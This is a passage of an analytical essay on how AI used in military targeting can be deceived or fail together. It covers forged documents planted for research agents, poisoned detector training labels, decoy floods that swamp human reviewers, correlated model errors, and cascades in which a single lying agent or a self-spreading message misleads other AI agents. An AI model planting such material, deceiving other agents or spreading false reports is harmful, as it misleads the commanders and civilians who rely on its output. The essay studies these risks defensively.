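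No public evidence shows that a missile missed because of tyres. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones hit bombers on several Russian airfields, and Ukrainian footage shows tyres on some of the aircraft. But people were helping to steer the drones, so the attack was a poor test of whether tyres fool a machine. Neither example clearly shows a machine being deceived, because the wooden launchers' reported effect has no clear link to machine recognition, and the tyres, which probably do have such a link, have no confirmed effect.

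### False documents in a language model's reading

Language models give a deceiver another route of attack, one that researchers can measure much more easily. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through the Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran.

A system that answers questions from documents usually works by retrieval. It searches a collection for passages related to the question, copies the best matches into a language model's input and has the model write an answer from them. A false document on the right subject is retrieved the same way as a true one, and it can mislead the system much as a forged letter misleads a person. The attacker needs no hidden command in the document and no access to the training data.

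Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested this on research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it. The documents imitated papers, news stories, blogs and posts, and were presented as coming from institutions of high, medium or low standing. The researchers checked by hand that each conclusion was false, then put the documents where the agents would find them. They counted a failure only when the final report endorsed the false conclusion.

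No report endorsed the conclusion without a false document, but adding one raised the average endorsement rate to 54.7 per cent across seven systems, including Google's Gemini Deep Research. Adding more false documents did not consistently raise the rate. Their position in the search results also made little difference, with average rates of 66.2 per cent when they were near the top and 64.5 per cent near the bottom.

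Timing mattered more. The conclusion was adopted in 40.5 per cent of reports when the false material arrived before the research began, in 44.2 per cent when it arrived in the middle, and in a much higher share when it arrived just before the agent wrote its report. A human staff officer faces a similar danger when an urgent message arrives ten minutes before a briefing.

The models could recognize the documents as misleading. Zhu and colleagues had kept only documents that five models, each with a search tool, had all classified as misleading, and three of those models also powered the open-source agents that the documents later deceived. A model will look for contradictions when asked whether a document is true, but may simply use the document when asked to write a report.

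Telling the agent to verify its evidence reduced the failures, and so did having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim, but even together these measures didn't eliminate them. One possible reason is that the checking agent searched the same collection, which still contained the false documents. An army would do better to have the checker use different sources.

These figures show what happens once a false document is within the system's reach, but an enemy would still have to get it there. Planting one in an army's own supply records is difficult. It is much easier with intelligence, because agencies deliberately collect material the enemy can write, such as intercepted messages, captured papers and social media posts.

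Access to true evidence does not always protect a model either. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built invented worlds containing 15,476 articles, so that models could not answer from memory. When they put one false article at the top of the first search, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 per cent. The models they tested were free to read several true articles that contradicted the false one, but they rarely searched further and stayed confident when wrong. Models newer than GPT-5 may do better, although Zhu and colleagues found the same weakness in 2026 models.

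Well-made forgeries deceive a model far more often than poor ones. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 correctly judged 96 per cent of realistic false claims when it saw no fabricated evidence. A baseline form of fabricated evidence lowered its accuracy only to 94 per cent, but by the second round of a stronger method, accuracy had fallen to 58.8 per cent. An army that tests its system with crude fakes could greatly overestimate how well the system resists deception.

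*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing command decisions. It gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and scored the quality of their decisions from 0 to 1. When conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources replaced 40 per cent of the tactical facts, the best model's score fell from 0.84 to 0.48. But no human officers took the test, and anyone would decide worse with that many facts in dispute.

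The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten professionals who hunt for computer intruders read real and machine-written threat reports. They were as likely to judge the fakes true as the real ones. Ten people are too few to settle much, but the result suggests that a person reading a single good forgery may be no safer than a model. However, a person who is handed a forged letter can remember who delivered it, while a commander who reads a model's summary of it may never learn that the letter existed.

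Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) similarly argues that propaganda has to reach people to work, whereas with data poisoning the user may never see the original manipulation. CEPA's *How to Make AI Tell the Truth* describes a trend of aiming misinformation at the systems governments rely on instead of at people, and says Russia, China and Iran are all trying to exploit it.

### Data as a target, including civilian data

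The AI that now informs commanders' decisions depends on large amounts of data, so whoever can corrupt the data can influence the decisions. Bresnick and Probasco argued in November 2026 that this makes data corruption a military strategy. They also warned that it could have profound consequences for civilian uses of data.

When a few analysts were reading a few hundred reports, most records were not worth falsifying because nobody on the other side would look at them. Software can read all of these records, so a freight invoice or a traffic count may now affect where an army thinks the enemy is. An army that collects more widely therefore gives its enemy more records worth falsifying.

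Much of that data exists for civilian purposes. Ships broadcast their positions to avoid collisions, and analysts use the same broadcasts to follow fleets. If an enemy fills a strait with false ship positions to hide a convoy, it may mislead the software that tracks the fleet, but also the port that schedules berths and a captain trying to avoid a tanker in fog. The enemy may not know or care who else uses the data.

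Imitation could also put civilians at risk. If military lorries copy the phone signals and routes of delivery vans to fool a model, the other side has a reason to suspect delivery vans. Soldiers who dress or drive like civilians have always created this danger, but a model that sorts every vehicle in a city by its data could flag thousands of vans at once.

It is unclear how much armies already do this. Bresnick and Probasco's argument is about incentives, and it is strongest for unauthenticated feeds that anyone can write to. An army can defend itself by ignoring such feeds, but it then loses part of the advantage it collected the data for.

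### More alarms than people can check

A deceiver may succeed just by producing so many false positives that reviewers cannot find the true ones, without making anyone believe a particular falsehood. The PLA scheme includes this method, using noise and false signals to clog the enemy's decision-making.

The hypothetical detector described earlier raised 90 correct alarms and 99 false ones among 10,000 vehicles. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, checking all 189 takes 31.5 hours, which four people can do in one eight-hour shift. If the enemy then puts out 300 decoys that set off the detector, there are 489 alarms to check, which takes 81.5 hours, and the share that are correct drops from 48 to 18 per cent.

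The same four people can check 192 alarms in a shift. If they take them in random order, they will reach about 35 of the 90 real launchers. They could instead check all 489 alarms, spending under four minutes on each and making more mistakes. Or the operator could raise the detector's threshold, which would remove some decoys but also some launchers. The enemy gains from every choice, even if the reviewers correctly reject every decoy they check.

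The calculation favors the defenders by assuming that people are as accurate in the eighth hour as in the first and that automation bias never leads them to approve an alarm without reading it. But it leaves out that computers can check some alarms against a second sensor, which would help the defenders a great deal if the decoys fooled only one kind of sensor.

Human review was under pressure before anyone added decoys. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics gave this warning at a hearing in Washington in September 2026. At the Iran campaign's pace of about 340 targets a day, checking each one for ten minutes would take 57 hours of work a day, and that counts only the targets US forces struck.

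### Could easier deception prevent a first strike?

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, is more hopeful. In his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, he argues that AI helps the side hiding its weapons as well as the side looking for them. Many strategists have feared that AI would let a nuclear power find all of a rival's mobile missiles and submarines and destroy them in a surprise attack. But AI might also make it harder to tell where those weapons are, and an attacker who cannot trust its own information cannot be sure that a first strike would succeed.

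A disarming strike would probably leave some launchers able to retaliate. If a country has 20 nuclear launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 20 is only about 36 per cent. If the country adds 80 decoys that the attacker cannot tell from real launchers, and the attacker has enough missiles for only 40 targets, the strike will destroy about 8 real launchers on average and leave about 12. Even one surviving launcher could destroy a city, so a sane government should hold back.

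That restraint depends on the attacker knowing that it may be wrong, but successful deception often produces false confidence. At Zhurihe, Blue fired because its picture of the battlefield looked good. The language models in Shah and Ozgur's experiment were confidently wrong, and a leader who receives a confident assessment may not see any uncertainty. Geist's argument works best when both sides advertise that they have decoys while keeping the details secret.

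Deception can also affect the country that fears an attack. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, warns that spoofed radars and misclassified surveillance could lead to unintended escalation. A government that doubts its warning system might wait for better evidence, as Geist would hope, or decide that waiting is too dangerous. PLA Daily warned of the second reaction in its 2020 commentary, which said that the temptation to strike first grows as AI shortens the time for decisions.

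His case is also much stronger for nuclear war than for conventional war. A nuclear first strike has to be almost perfect, so a few good decoys can ruin it. A conventional commander who expects half of the targets to be fake may still attack if missiles are plentiful and the real ones are worth hitting.

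## Can one flaw make many systems fail together?

One flaw can mislead every system that contains it, and a backup helps only if it fails for different reasons than the main system. Language models from rival companies share many mistakes, so buying from several suppliers gives less protection than one might expect. US forces now depend on a few companies for much of their AI, though the published measurements of shared failures cover language models and ordinary software, not military detectors.

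### Why three detectors can be little better than one

If three detectors each miss 10 per cent of targets and their misses are independent, only 0.1 per cent of targets are missed by all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that one fifth of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as a gap in the pictures that all three learned from. The shared cause makes all three miss 2 per cent of targets together. Each detector also misses another 8 per cent separately, which is a chance of 0.08 / 0.98, or about 0.082, for each of the remaining targets. The chance that all three miss is then

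0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205,

or about 2 per cent. That is twenty times the figure for independent misses, although no single detector has become any worse. The table uses the same invented numbers.

| Event | If misses are independent | If one fifth of misses have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| All three detectors miss | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| At least two of three miss, so a majority vote fails | 2.8% | 3.9% |
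| All five miss, after the army adds two more detectors | 0.001% | 2.0% |

When the detectors share a cause of failure, the two extra ones add almost no protection. A shared cause does less harm to the majority vote, but only because separate misses already cause most of its failures.

Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. It is still the default way to model common-cause failure in safety standards for electronic control systems, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026). *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies it to three AI agents whose answers a program combines by majority vote. Agents built on different models usually share a prompt template, a source of evidence and some training data. The voting program can also fail, and adding agents does not reduce that risk. The sensor fusion system is the equivalent weak point in the invented targeting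 chain.

Using the beta factor means assuming that the shared cause occurs at a steady rate, but an enemy may be able to produce it at will. If a certain pattern of mud defeats all three detectors and occurs on 2 per cent of vehicles, a launcher crew that discovers this can paint the pattern on every launcher. A low beta factor in peacetime tests therefore puts no limit on what an attack could do. The enemy still needs an attack that works on all three detectors, and the evidence on whether attacks transfer between systems is mixed. They transferred well in RAND's small picture-sorting experiment, but only one of the FlyTrap umbrellas worked on commercial drones.

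### Separate programmers, shared bugs

Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs. Software engineers had hoped that such programs would fail independently, and in 1986 Knight and Leveson tested this by having 27 programmers at two universities each independently write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

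In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies as the programmers. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million random test cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification that all the agents had worked from.

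Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average in the million cases, and a group of three that decided by majority failed 131 times. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once. About 68 per cent of the 17,296 possible groups never failed, so the others must have failed about 416 times each on average, more than the average single program. Voting prevents failures from a bug that only one of the three programs has, but not from one that two of them share.

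Armed forces could repeat this mistake when they buy detectors. If an army gives three companies the same requirements and forgets to mention snow, it may receive three detectors that fail in snow.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models firms that rank job applicants and shows that they can do worse as a group when they all adopt one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own method. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the total loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. But both papers model markets without an enemy who searches for the algorithm's mistakes.

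Algorithms with different names can also form a monoculture. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

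Models can be expected to share wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, including to people. But a second opinion that repeats the same mistake is little help, whatever the reason. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

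Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, where an applicant whom every firm rejects is like a launcher that every detector misses. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview anywhere, but in the simulation about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of this agreement was error.

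In a later test, described in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 more recent models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model based on how often each pair failed together predicted 2.3 per cent. The gap suggests that testing models in pairs can underestimate how often they all fail together, although 17 is a small count and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared failure.

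In the worked example, any two of the three detectors both miss about 2.7 per cent of targets. A tester who knew only the results for single detectors and pairs could not tell whether all three miss 2.7 per cent of targets together or none. To find out, the tester has to show all three the same targets and count the ones that every detector misses.

Commanders also ask for forecasts, such as whether an enemy will attack this month. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 forecasting questions to versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini that are now old. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means that errors rise and fall together exactly. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. The measure exaggerates the problem somewhat because it subtracts the same outcome from every forecast, so two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to everything would score 1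 without sharing a misconception.

### How much a different model helps

The chance that two models make the same yes-or-no mistake depends on how often each is wrong and on how closely their errors are correlated. If each is wrong with probability *p* and the correlation is *ρ*, both are wrong with probability

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

The worked example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found higher values when they asked 15 open language models to judge the same factual claims. They read each model's judgement from its internal activity, and with one method of doing so, the correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

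For two models that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, that difference would lower the rate of joint errors from about 4.2 to 3.3 per cent. Cutting both models' error rates to 8 per cent would help about as much, without mixing families. In the experiment, mixing helped even less. Both models accepted 9.8 per cent of the false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9 per cent in mixed pairs. With a second method of reading the models, mixed pairs did slightly worse. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so a buyer would learn much more from testing a particular pair than from checking who made the models.

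In a small test in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), replacing one of two identical models with a different one significantly reduced shared failures in all six comparisons, but choosing the replacement from another company had no consistent further benefit. The test included only one replacement from the same company and one from elsewhere, so it is weak evidence about companies in general. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) offers an explanation for such weak results: companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same earlier models, and check their work with the same tests. It recommends measuring the correlation between models' failures again whenever a model changes. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of release, so it would have to do this almost continuously.

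### A few companies behind many systems

The Maven Smart System now does the work of several older systems, and NATO bought a version of it in 2025. Elbaum (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that the Pentagon's most advanced systems depend on models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. His examples are Maven and Anduril's Lattice software, which links sensors to weapons. Having three models on GenAI.mil is better than having one, but a flaw in any of them could still affect a very large number of staff.

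These products also share dependencies that their users do not see. Military developers often start from the same open datasets and pretrained models, so a single poisoned dataset could affect detectors from several makers. Amazon's cloud holds classified intelligence data and supports Maven. A fault in a shared cloud would be more likely to take systems offline than to make them give wrong answers, much as a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed civilian computers in 2024.

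When a military uses a commercial model, an enemy can buy access to the public version, practise attacks on it and hope that they also work on the military version. Elbaum worries that rivals could catch up through distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model to imitate a better one's answers. An enemy could also use a good imitation in place of the original to design attacks. Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon get new models before the public does, which would also delay an enemy's chance to practise on the public version.

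It is much harder to say how concentrated military detectors are. Outsiders cannot estimate a beta factor for US forces because they do not know how many of Maven's detectors share a model or a dataset, or how GenAI.mil's users divide their work among the three products.

### The court ruling on Anthropic

US officials already treat a supplier's control over its model as a security risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic's Claude from its supply chain. In the contract dispute behind the case, Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and Hegseth demanded terms that allowed all lawful uses.

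The court's reasoning went beyond the contract. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. It also held that the law does not require a bad motive.

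That argument would apply to any company that keeps updating a model, because one new version can change the behaviour of every system that adopts it, whether the change comes from company policy, an honest mistake, a dishonest employee or an intruder. The court's concern was narrower. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. The ruling is good evidence that officials are concerned about suppliers, but not that Anthropic tampered with a model or that an enemy could do so.

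Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In August Judge Rita Lin had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model" and called the government's record "slim". On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

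Excluding a supplier also reduces the diversity of suppliers. US forces had used Claude through Maven in the campaign against Iran, and officials then ordered its removal within 180 days. Removing it ends the Pentagon's exposure to one company's decisions but makes the Pentagon more dependent on the remaining companies.

### When diversity is worth its cost

The best argument for a common system is that engineers can inspect it once and repair it for everyone. Ten different detectors need ten sets of tests, and a force that spreads its testers thinly across them may end up with ten bad detectors. A flaw in the least used one may go unnoticed for years.

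Suppose an army can give all its units one model or divide them equally among four, and an enemy has a 20 per cent chance (an invented figure) of finding a usable flaw in any given model. With one model, the chance that the enemy can mislead the whole force is also 20 per cent. With four models whose flaws are independent, that chance falls to 0.16 per cent, but the chance that the enemy can mislead at least a quarter of the force rises to 59 per cent. On average, the enemy can mislead a fifth of the force either way.

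In this example, using different models makes small failures more common and total failure much rarer, but leaves the average damage unchanged. If the army could halve the enemy's chance of success by putting all its testers on a single model, that model would do better on average. A single model might then be the right choice for software that drafts supply requests. Four models might be better for an air-defence force that could fight on after losing a quarter of its radars but not after losing all of them, even if the average damage were higher. The case for four models is weaker if they share training data, because their flaws would no longer be independent.

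Engineers also cannot start repairing a flaw in a common system until someone notices it, and retraining may not remove it from a learned model. A second model can help expose errors by disagreeing with the first. If two models are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.26, the second will avoid about two thirds of the first one's errors. Those disagreements give staff a reason to look, but they get no warning when both models make the same mistake.

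Gorbett and colleagues found a partial way around this that doesn't require knowing the truth. They gave both models the same pair of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must both have accepted the same false one. The check misses cases in which both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, which are probably the more dangerous errors for a commander.

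Repairs can also put a shared system out of service for everyone at once, much as US forces lost the use of the Patriot in 2003. An army with a second system could have kept fighting with that one while engineers repaired the first.

A poor model is still not worth buying just because it is different. Chen found that combining models rarely beat using the best single one on tasks where answers can be checked. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that a group of strong programs can be very reliable even if their failures are closely correlated. In the worked example, one detector that missed 1.5 per cent of targets would do better than the three weaker ones combined.

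Diversity helps most when a system uses different kinds of sensor. If a camera and a radar each miss 10 per cent of targets for unrelated reasons, only 1 per cent of targets will escape both. That is half the rate for the three camera detectors with a shared flaw, with one fewer device. A convincing decoy might still fool both sensors, and both rely on the same fusion software.

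## Can one error spread through connected systems?

An error can spread between systems that have no flaw in common, because each system takes the previous one's output as its input. One missed software update cost a trading firm over $460 million after 45 minutes of automated trading. In experiments, a single lying AI agent usually kept a group of honest ones from finding the truth. Nobody has published measurements of how far an error travels through a military network. Gaps between these networks probably limit the spread for now, but armed forces are working to close them.

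### Normal accidents

Normal accident theory grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Four things failed there, and the sociologist Charles Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal* that the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Three of the failures had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Together they produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

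Perrow attributes such accidents to complex interactions combined with tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly see, for example through a feedback loop or a shared component. Coupling is tight when steps follow quickly in a fixed order, with little slack and no alternative method. An assembly line has simple interactions, so a fault in the middle is easy to trace. A university has complex interactions but is loosely coupled, because someone else can take over an absent lecturer's course. A system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody foresaw, which is "normal" because the design makes it inevitable, though it may be very rare. Perrow puts military early warning in this group.

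Safeguards can make a system less safe, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown, according to the publisher's summary of Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. An army could make a similar mistake by adding a second model to check the detector's alarms against the fused picture. If a false alarm is already in that picture, the second model will probably confirm it, and the officer will see two systems agree.

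Perrow also describes a dilemma about who should be in charge. Tight coupling calls for fast central decisions, but when interactions are complex, often only the people closest to the equipment can work out what is going wrong.

The Fermi example comes from Dulac, Marais and Leveson's *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011). They think Perrow is too pessimistic because he considers only adding redundant parts to make a system safer, when designers could loosen the coupling instead. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors with few, carefully controlled handovers between them. Controllers also keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake.

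War tends to use up that kind of slack. Dulac and colleagues note that an aircraft carrier can delay or cancel flights in peacetime without serious consequences, but in war safety has to compete with speed. An army may therefore be more tightly coupled in its first week of fighting than it was in exercises.

An enemy can also make normal accidents more likely. In Perrow's account, several things have to go wrong together by chance, but an enemy can make them coincide, for example by jamming a radio link while it sets out a decoy. Perrow also notes that a serious failure rarely becomes a catastrophe. Hundreds of chemical plants could have had a disaster like the one at Bhopal in India, but for decades only one did, because most leaks lacked some other condition, such as a crowded neighbourhood downwind. Similarly, a false report could reach every headquarters in an army without hurting anyone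 if the other conditions for harm were missing.

### A simple model of spread

Suppose each wrong output reaches *k* other systems, and each of them accepts it with probability *q* and passes it on in the same way. On average, one wrong output then leads directly to

*R* = *kq*

more. Epidemiologists use the same kind of number for infections.

If *k* is 4 and *q* is 0.2, *R* is 0.8. The first error leads to 0.8 further errors on average, those lead to 0.64, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.8), or five affected systems including the first. If *q* is 0.3, *R* is 1.2 and the average total grows without limit in the model. It reaches about 32 systems after ten rounds and about 225 after twenty, though the network would eventually limit the spread. An army could bring *R* back below 1 by removing one of each system's four connections, which gives 0.9, or by lowering *q* through better checks,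 including human ones.

Even when each affected system passes an error to an average of 1.2 others (an *R* of 1.2), about 60 per cent of errors die out by chance. An army might see three errors die out and wrongly conclude that its network was safe.

An *R* below 1 can also be dangerous if the chain is short and ends in a weapon. Suppose each system passes its output to only one other, which accepts it 90 per cent of the time. *R* is then 0.9, and the error will die out in a long enough chain. But the invented targeting chain has only about four handovers between the detector and the rocket battery, so the error has a 66 per cent chance of reaching the battery.

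The model treats all systems alike, but a few may do most of the spreading. In 12 experimental runs reported in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 318 AI agents picked up a self-spreading message. Of these, 53 per cent passed it to nobody, while the most active 20 per cent caused 69 per cent of the spread. In an army, a sensor fusion system that feeds dozens of headquarters could likewise spread an error widely, and a low average *R* would not reveal that risk.

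The model also assumes that systems accept or reject an error independently. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which models failures among agents as an epidemic, notes that shared prompts and model versions can make failures cluster. Suppose the four receiving systems run identical software, so that either all accept an error or none does. With *q* at 0.3, *R* is still 1.2, but about 88 per cent of errors now die out and the rest spread much faster, so testers would see fewer but more severe cascades.

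The model leaves out corrections, time and the harm an error does. It also keeps *q* constant, although a claim that arrives by three routes is more convincing than one that arrives once.

### How a false track gains support

In the invented targeting chain, an error can look better supported as it passes from one system to the next. Suppose the enemy hides a transmitter by the road to imitate a missile launcher's signals, and a milk lorry drives past at dusk. The fusion system starts a track, a running record of an object's position.

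| Step | What happens | Sources the target list shows | Sources that really exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A radio receiver picks up the transmitter, and the fusion system starts a track labelled "possible launcher" | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A language model reads the fusion system's log and mentions a possible launcher in its intelligence summary, which the fusion system then takes in | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | A neighbouring brigade's software copies the track, gives it a new number and sends it back | 3 | 1 |
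| 4 | The fusion system sends the drone to look, and the detector, which uses a lower threshold near suspected targets, marks the lorry | 4 | 1, plus a weak second one |

The officer sees four sources in agreement and approves the strike. Only the camera has provided new evidence, and even that is weaker than it looks, because the detector would not have flagged the same lorry on another road.

The detector in the earlier example, with its 90 per cent hit rate and 1 per cent false-alarm rate, was right in about 48 per cent of its alarms. If the radio receiver is equally accurate, a second, independent alarm from it would multiply the odds by 90 and raise the probability to about 98.8 per cent. If the second alarm is only a copy of the first, the probability stays at 48 per cent, but software that counts the two as independent will report 98.8 per cent.

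Designers can prevent double counting by labelling every report with its origin. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking origins for AI agents, which can treat another agent's output as a premise and store it for reuse. The second step in the table is the hardest to protect, because a language model that turns a log entry into a sentence may leave out the entry's origin. The third step should be easier to protect, provided both brigades' software keeps the original track number.

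Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a similar sequence in a hypothetical electricity grid. An attacker corrupts a source that an AI assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. An operator under time pressure accepts it. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information, which delays containment.

The false track can also end up in the training data. After the strike, the software labels the drone's footage "launcher, destroyed". If engineers retrain the detector on confirmed strikes, they will train it to classify a milk lorry as a launcher. One picture would make almost no difference, since the Dutch team that poisoned detectors of military vehicles needed hundreds. But if the enemy repeats the trick along a whole front, the wrong labels accumulate, and the detector retrained on them makes more mistakes, which add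 more wrong labels. Someone who inspected the wreck would notice the error, but the wreck is in enemy territory.

An error saved in a document store can resurface much sooner. A system writing the next day's summary may retrieve the previous day's and report that launchers use the road regularly.

This example assumes that every link is automatic and that nobody tracks origins, so it is close to the worst case. No public record shows the whole sequence happening in a real force.

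### Three civilian cascades

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, an investment company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose price follows the US stock market. The program relied on a misleading number, trading volume, to set its pace. It aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of two US regulators, reports that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, then bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the selling program sped up although few real buyers were left. In one stretch of 14 seconds, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Much of the activity was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly,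 just as three of the four sources on the target list were the same signal.

The fall spread to shares when traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. Many firms' programs then paused automatically, as designed, to give people time to check for bad data. The pauses removed buyers from the market, and some shares sold for a penny. Perrow warned that safeguards can cause this kind of harm.

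A different safeguard worked when the futures exchange halted trading for five seconds, after which the price of the futures recovered. In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues report that the price had fallen 5.1 per cent in about 13 minutes and rose 6.4 per cent in the next 23. They conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. The main share indices ended the day about 3 per cent down, and the exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades made at extreme prices.

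On 1 August 2012, an error on one server led the US trading firm Knight Capital to lose over $460 million. A technician had installed new software on only seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new system accidentally switched it on. The old code no longer counted completed trades, so it kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

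Knight's systems held information that could have stopped this. One component registered that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the server. Another sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those too. Most of the damage stayed within Knight, but the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight was doing over half the trading in them.

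The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 spread in a different way. According to the company's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), its security software expected 20 input fields but an update supplied 21, which made Windows computers crash. A bug in the program meant to check updates let this one through. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. In its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it promised to release such updates in stages.

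The CrowdStrike update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*, 2024). The insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, directly lost $5.4 billion (*CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500*). A quarter of those companies had disruptions, including all the airlines (Axios, *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage*, 2024).

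In the simple model, *k* was 8.5 million for the first step and zero after that, because the crashed computers did not crash one another. The computers failed from a common cause, and the cascade came afterwards in the businesses that depended on them.

Some of this applies to armed forces. Each fault was small, and automated systems caused most of the damage before people understood what was happening. Knight's attempted repair made things worse, and a headquarters could make the same mistake if it withdrew one faulty system and switched everyone to another with the same fault. CrowdStrike sends out this type of update quickly to keep up with attackers. The Pentagon gives a similar reason for wanting new AI models within 30 days, and it would face a similar risk if it gave them to everyone at once.

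Other features of markets do not carry over to war. Nobody can reverse a missile strike the way an exchange can cancel a trade, and Scharre pointed out that war has no regulator to call a halt. Markets are also much more tightly connected than most armies. Every trader sees the same prices almost instantly and many let programs act on them, whereas a false track usually has to pass through several organisations before anyone fires. The civilian cases therefore show how fast errors can spread in a tightly connected system, but they are not evidence of how tightly connected an army is.

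### False reports among AI agents

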